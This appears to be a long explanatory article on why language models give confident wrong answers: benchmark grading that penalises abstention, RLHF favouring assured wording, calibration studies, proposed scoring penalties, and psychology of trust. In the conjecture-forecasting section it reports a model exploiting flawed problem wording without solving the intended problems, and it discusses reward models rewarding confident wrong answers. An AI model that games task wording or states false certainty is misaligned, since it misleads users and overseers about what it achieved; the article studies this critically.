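| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting only 0.1 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order, giving GPT-5-mini 13.9 points per 100 questions and o4-mini 12.9. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy did not come from a lack of knowledge. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

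This kind of grading is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little.

It is harder to establish how much these scores shape released models. Kalai and colleagues do not measure the effect, though they say that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Developers who face the same benchmarks also produce very different models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified invented species of microbes and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. Grading can encourage guessing, but developers can still train models to abstain.

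### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so the expected score is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. The 2025 preprint misprints the 3-point penalty as 2. The table shows the expected score of an answer at four thresholds.

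| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some national exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The new idea is to state the penalty to the model, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of a separate hallucination test. How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty, so if the penalty is hidden, no single abstention rate is right for every test. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

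In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also added a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
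| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. However, the check raised every score under the stated penalty.

Stating the rule also changed how the models answered. Without the check, Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty. But this was not enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models had negative scores without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

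By late 2026, evaluators seem to have only partly adopted the idea. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a fixed confidence threshold of 50%. Live in the Future reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists a hallucination rate next to accuracy. Researchers have also begun to study how open models respond to stated rules, as in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). None of this changes the scoring of the main benchmarks, which is what Kalai and colleagues proposed to change.

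Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but this does not replace a penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question wrong and stated 0% confidence in each answer would have a perfect calibration score.

Evaluators also have reasons to hesitate. Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike and gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess", which may be what a user needs.

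### Training on human preferences

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't check a date in an answer, they may choose the answer that sounds more confident, and the reward model will learn to favour confident wording whether or not the date is right.

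Even a mild preference among raters for assured answers could greatly increase how often a model gives them. Suppose raters choose an assured answer over an equally accurate hedged one 60% of the time. The usual reward model sets the chance of this choice to 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward, so d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers typically train the model to maximise the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of assured wording by e^(d/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A model that began by using each wording half the time would then use the assured one 98% of the time.

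The direct evidence is weaker than this arithmetic might suggest. In the best-known comparison, from 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the later version less so. But post-training changed more than one thing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences. It also measures the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, which may differ from the certainty in its wording.

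Some loss of calibration may even be a sign of success, because the bound above implies that a model that stops producing falsehoods about unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Being less calibrated than the base model is therefore not necessarily a flaw, though δ is a different measure from calibration on multiple-choice questions.

Recent work mostly repeats the claim or supports it indirectly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) links overconfidence to binary grading and to RLHF that exploits flaws in the reward. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* says, citing earlier studies, that RLHF induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A preference for agreeable answers makes a preference for confident ones more plausible, but the two are separate effects.

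Similar problems can arise when a language model grades the answers. WildBench's graders score answers out of ten, giving 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer. They also cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

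Preference training can also reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and related methods made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The difference may arise because raters can recognise a well-known conspiracy theory but not a wrong birthday. RLHF thus plausibly causes assured wording mainly where raters cannot check the answer.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

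Mohsin and colleagues claim that no computable model can avoid hallucination. One of their proofs uses Cantor's diagonalization method. They list all models as h₀, h₁, h₂, ... and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, .... They then define the "true" answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the true answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input.

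The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on the birthday case. The truth in it is an artificial function, built to disagree with the models, and the guaranteed error could be on a question that nobody would ask. It also counts any mismatch as a hallucination, so a model that answers "I don't know" to its assigned input is still wrong. (A further proof, meant to show that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, contains a slip. It assigns input k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model again gets only one input. A different assignment would repair it.)

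Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any model must be wrong about infinitely many programs, but they allow it only two answers, 0 and 1. A system that could also answer "I don't know" could avoid ever being wrong. It could run each program for an hour, then answer "it stops" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't, though it would often be unhelpful.

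Mohsin and colleagues recognise that a model can abstain, but they treat a refusal as a different kind of failure, incompleteness. Kalai and colleagues consider abstaining the solution. They argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which responds "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with these.

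The two positions are compatible because no model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false answers by leaving enough questions unanswered. In practice, the number of useful answers it would lose depends on how well its confidence separates correct answers from false ones.

Mohsin and colleagues make another argument that applies more directly to everyday errors. A model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it will have gaps in its knowledge however long it trains. But it does not have to fill those gaps with invented details, such as a made-up date.

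### What the bound covers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* states that its result does not prove hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can avoid it by giving up some calibration. The single-occurrence version also assumes that the facts are random and independent, that each has one correct wording, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect even higher error rates where it fails.

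The single-occurrence theorem covers a model that relies only on its training examples. A chatbot that can find the obituary when a user asks for the birthday has information that the theorem leaves out, and it may well answer correctly. Studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that search reduces hallucinations.

The grading argument applies with or without search. When a search finds nothing, or finds two conflicting dates, a guess still scores higher on a right-or-wrong test than "I don't know". Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word the user supplied.

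## How well does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A model can only abstain from the right questions if its confidence score separates its errors from its correct answers. The score can come from the model's internal probabilities, the agreement among its answers to the same question, or a confidence rating it generates when asked. These scores often differ for the same answer, so whether a model counts as well calibrated depends on which one the researchers measured.

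### Three sources of a confidence figure

At each step, a language model computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the scores z of the option letters and turn them into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

If a model scores options A to D at 3, 1, 0 and 0, A has a probability of 81%. Using these probabilities to measure confidence works less well for free text, because "1 January" and "New Year's Day" are the same answer but have separate probabilities. For free text, researchers can use a method called P(True), in which they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the internal probability of the word "true". Both methods need access to the model's scores, which many commercial services withhold.

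Internal probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write out their reasoning, then added the words "So, the answer is" and measured the probability each model gave each option. All nine were overconfident. But as Michael and colleagues point out, if the reasoning already ends with "the answer should be C", the model will almost certainly write C next. The probability then mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong.

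Researchers measure agreement by asking the same question several more times and computing the share of answers that match the first. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would score zero. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested, first groups answers by meaning so that different wording doesn't count as disagreement. These methods require extra runs and miss errors that the model makes every time.

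The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 25 as a random guess among four options. Other prompts offer a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". This works with any chatbot, but the model generates its answer in the same way as the rest of its text, so the answer may only imitate how people express certainty. In one test by Michael and colleagues, models without built-in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% about nine times out of ten, as people tend to. Fewer than 1% of the internal probabilities the researchers examined were multiples of 5%.

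In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence measures on the same 99 trivia questions. They had no access to internal probabilities, so they replaced P(True) with a second request for a number. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Confidence figure | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
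|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Stated in a second request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst for both models. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent ways, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The rewording moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, so a system that shows users only answers above 80% would have shown those answers under one wording and hidden them under another.

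Grading errors can also distort the results, because a confident correct answer that the grader marks wrong looks like overconfidence. Automatic scoring gave DeepSeek an accuracy of 86%, but a manual check raised it to 91%.

### Forecasts for unsolved conjectures

Trivia questions have known answers that may appear in the training data. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about unsolved problems. In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies that reviewed each other's work.

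The researchers left 13 conjectures out of the main analysis. Eight had already been solved when the model made its forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it was preparing the list. Three had no clear true-or-false form. The wording of the other two omitted necessary conditions, and the model's answers exploited those omissions without settling the intended problems.

On the remaining 87, the average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, or 10.3%. All nine come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

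| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were too high in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 is the difference between the average forecast and the success rate. The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

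The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more accounted for four of the nine solutions. Picking 17 at random would yield fewer than two on average.

The ranking is still much less informative than it looks from the figures. If the model had stated the true success rate of each band, its Brier score would have been 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 for a constant forecast of 10.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over its actual score of 0.351 would come from lowering the forecasts overall.

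Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible simplification as a proof. It gave 90% confidence to only one of the 87 conjectures, and it reduced that one to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

The model kept only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, which probably made it look more overconfident. Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, and this rule tends to keep the conjectures whose estimates are too high. The design can't separate this effect from a general tendency to forecast too high.

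The evidence for the ranking is also weaker than the AUROC alone suggests. Five of the nine solved conjectures belong to two groups with closely related proofs. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. They also did not report how much effort the model spent on each problem, so it may have worked longer on those it had rated highly. Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover.

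### Easy and hard questions

The difficulty of the conjectures may explain part of the gap. Michael and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with a set of questions called LifeEval. They gave a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

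| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence fell less than their accuracy as the questions became harder, and they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. It can arise whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, without any motive to appear competent.

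The effect was much larger in some models than in others. For Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1, overconfidence rose by only 0.05 for each unit of difficulty. On average, the five models built for reasoning had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and their training data may have included the life tables.

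ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physical situations, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score and was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly, but they were right more often than that. Some options may have been more likely than others.

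Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had lower Brier scores than the human tester. The fourth column of the table shows the score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
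| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The models' lead of about 0.002 is smaller than the variation between their own runs, and it comes from their higher accuracy. Compared with giving the same confidence for every question, the human's confidence figures improved the score by 0.103, Opus's by 0.079 and Gemini Pro's by 0.040. The human also had the best ECE. But the human was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

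Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better if it had stated 55% confidence every time. It was one of the most recently released models in the test, so newer models are not always better calibrated. Within each family and generation, however, the larger model had the lower (better) Brier score.

### Answers presented as the model's own

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training did not show which change had harmed its calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They tested base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and measured the probabilities the models internally assigned to the answer options.

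| Version | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 0.220 |

Post-training therefore caused most of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, although it also made the models more accurate. The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, in which reward models often scored confident answers higher, whether or not they were correct. This supports the idea that preference training can reward models for sounding confident.

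They then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given an answer. They placed each of the four options in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's part, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

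Three of the four options were wrong each time, so the extra confidence was mostly in wrong answers. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the model's part of the conversation. Sycophancy would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

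### Answers from documents

Many companies now use models as agents that search files and report what they find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the full collection. Each time, it had to give an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

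With the full collection, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, while its average confidence fell only from 98.5% to about 98%. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers to questions about the full collection had a confidence of at least 80%.

That share depends on the grading, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez provisionally corrected for this, the share fell to about 50%. Confident errors were still common, but the models had no option to abstain, so the test can't show how many of these errors they would have avoided with one.

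### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience does let models decline. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these groups,

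net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model with 68% accuracy fails to answer 32% of questions correctly, so a hallucination rate of 70% means that it gives a wrong answer to 0.70 × 32%, or about 22%, of all questions.

These numbers are close to those of a current model. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of questions and have a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in its row follow from those two.

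| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The error rate among the questions a model answers is more useful to a user who has just received an answer. Excluding partly correct answers, this rate is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but its answers are less reliable for a user who can't check them.

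The hallucination rate can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. The one that answers 50% correctly has a rate of 10/50, or 20%, while the one that answers 80% correctly has a rate of 10/20, or 50%. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reports is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which should be read alongside the model's accuracy.

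In 2025 the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Easier questions don't explain the rise to 54, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original.

### Repairs

The classic repair for internal probabilities is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

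P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of examples with known answers. With the scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 from above, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of option A from 81% to 55%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answers don't change.

Temperature scaling adjusts forecasts with a single number, so it can't correct every kind of error. For a yes-or-no forecast, a higher temperature moves the probability towards 50% but never past it. All the forecasts for the conjectures were at least 50%, so temperature scaling could not have brought their Brier score below 0.25. A correction that also shifts the forecasts would have worked better. Subtracting 2.8 from the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of every forecast would have turned 50% into about 6% and 80% into about 20%, and the expected number of solutions would have been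 about nine. The size of this shift was chosen using the results, so the correction would need to be tested on new conjectures.

Developers can also train a model to state better figures by scoring them with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. If the true chance is q and the model states p, its expected penalty is

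q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Squaring the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome makes the expected penalty lowest when p equals the true probability q. If q = 0.7, stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% has one of 0.30. Without the square, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

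Researchers have developed several methods for training models to state their confidence. Meyer and colleagues mention LoVeC (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to attach a confidence figure to each statement in a long answer, and ORCE (2026), which trains the model's answers and its stated confidence separately. Such methods require access to the model's parameters, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply them.

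Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring method that rewards abstention and relies on the same confidence figures. At a stated threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, so it would have answered every question and scored −0.71 points per question. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% for 97 of its answers, and 92 of those were right. If it had declined the rest, it would have scored +0.38 points per question.

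Some fixes change only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's part of the conversation before asking how confident the model is. In their MMLU test, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on average by 0.10 when confidence was measured with P(True), 0.18 when it was given as a percentage, and 0.26 when it was given as a phrase. The change takes little extra work, but the models remained overconfident, since the probabilities of the four options still added up to more than 100%.

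Ozaki and colleagues identified phrases that accompanied high confidence in models' reasoning, such as "looking options" (their software removed common words), and told the models to avoid them. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in seven of nine models. They report no drop in performance, but the accuracy of one model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell from 62% to 25%. Its ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, so it would look like the greatest success if judged by ECE alone. It is also doubtful that avoiding the phrases explains the lower ECE, because telling the models to use them lowered ECE in five of the nine.

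### Does calibration carry over to new domains?

Developers usually fit a correction to a model's stated confidence on one set of questions and then apply it to others. This works only if the model makes similar errors on both. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were, on average, overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and underconfident on science trivia.

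Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right but stated an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Lee used only three texts and chose them to contradict stereotypes (the 17-year-old's answer was the most formal), so the results don't show how often models make such errors.

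Three of those models were also in the document test. The table compares two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It also includes the forecasts about conjectures, which came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching texts to ages | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
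| Claude Fable 5 | Matching texts to ages | 67% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 92% | 89% |

No single correction fits all of these tasks. A temperature of about 2.65 would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence on the documents from 98.5% to 83%, which matches its accuracy. The same temperature would lower its confidence on the age task from 64% to 55%, making it underconfident by eight points where its average confidence had been right. Claude Fable 5 would need higher confidence on the age task and slightly lower confidence on the documents.

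To check a model's stated confidence, developers need graded answers from the domain where people will use the model. They need roughly 140 answers marked 90% confident to estimate the accuracy of those answers to within about five percentage points, and roughly 140 more for each other confidence level they want to check.

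## Why do people believe fluent and confident answers?

Most users have no verified answers to check a model against, so they judge an answer by whether it is coherent, how easy it is to read, how confident it sounds and what kind of source it comes from. Psychologists studied these cues long before chatbots existed, mostly with human advisers or simulated cockpits.

The experiments also measured different things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues) distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) likewise separates scepticism about an answer, checking it, and using it in a decision. People who rate an answer as more credible won't necessarily act on it.

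### Coherent stories

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave psychology graduate students a personality sketch of a student called Tom W., supposedly written years earlier by a psychologist using personality tests. The sketch described him as intelligent, orderly and uninterested in other people. More than 95% of the participants thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although far more students were in humanities or education. Yet their median guess was that predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

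Kahneman and Tversky used the term "illusion of validity" for the unwarranted confidence that people feel when the evidence fits a conclusion well, however weak the evidence is. In another experiment, they described pairs of aptitude tests that all predicted university grades equally well. Participants were more confident in predictions from two tests whose scores usually agreed than from two tests with unrelated scores. They should have been less confident. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best combined prediction has a correlation with grades of

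R = r · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with an outcome, their combined correlation with it is 0.57 when the tests are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.42 when the correlation between them is 0.8, because strongly correlated tests mostly repeat the same information.

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer resembles the second of two correlated tests. It usually supports the answer, which makes the response more coherent but adds little independent evidence. Asking again can have the same effect, because models sometimes repeat an error on every run. If the illusion of validity applies here, users will become more certain of a wrong answer when the model elaborates on it. This is an inference, because Kahneman and Tversky measured people's confidence in their own predictions, not their acceptance of someone else's.

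### Easy reading

Fluency is how easily people read and understand something. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out strongly or weakly from the background. Participants judged the less visible statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The colours had no bearing on whether the statements were true, so the ease of reading must have caused the difference.

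Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that people rated false statements as truer when they had seen them before, even when they knew the correct answer. One of the statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained participants on a set of statements where the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards, they tended to judge new easy-to-read statements false. This suggests that people associate fluency with truth because the two have usually gone together in their experience. Participants needed feedback on many statements to unlearn this habit, and chatbot users rarely get such feedback.

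Older experiments using colour contrast and repetition show that fluency can change judgments of truth. A chatbot's false answers are usually as well written as its true ones, so if polished prose has a similar effect, it should raise belief in both. These experiments don't show how much fluency contributes to people's acceptance of a chatbot's answers. To test the effect of prose, researchers need to vary the style and the accuracy of AI answers separately.

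### Confident advisers

People also treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a tendency known as the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked participants to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. Participants tended to prefer him to the more moderate adviser, and they thought he knew more.

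In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, participants adopted more of the AI's suggestions when it displayed higher confidence, even though its accuracy was the same. This is direct evidence that displaying higher confidence makes people accept more of an AI's suggestions. However, the AI displayed its confidence as a percentage, so the experiment does not show that an assured tone has an equally large effect.

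Confidence can count against an adviser who turns out to be wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked participants to evaluate witnesses in a trial. At first, participants found confident witnesses more credible. When they learned that a witness had made an error, they trusted him less if he had been confident about that point. They could then find a less confident witness more credible than a confident one.

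This correction depends on people discovering the error. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that participants who saw advisers' records gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident but inaccurate. When the records were unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will be least likely to check the answers that sound most certain.

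### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a computer aid for a simulated flight task. The aid was usually right, but many students followed its wrong instructions even when other instruments, which the researchers had told them were completely reliable, contradicted it. Students with the aid also missed more of the events it failed to report than students working without it.

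Complacency is a lapse in monitoring a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it alternated between high and low. The lapses largely disappeared when monitoring was the volunteers' only task.

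In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people direct their attention. People with a usually reliable aid look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in. This affects experts as well as beginners, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

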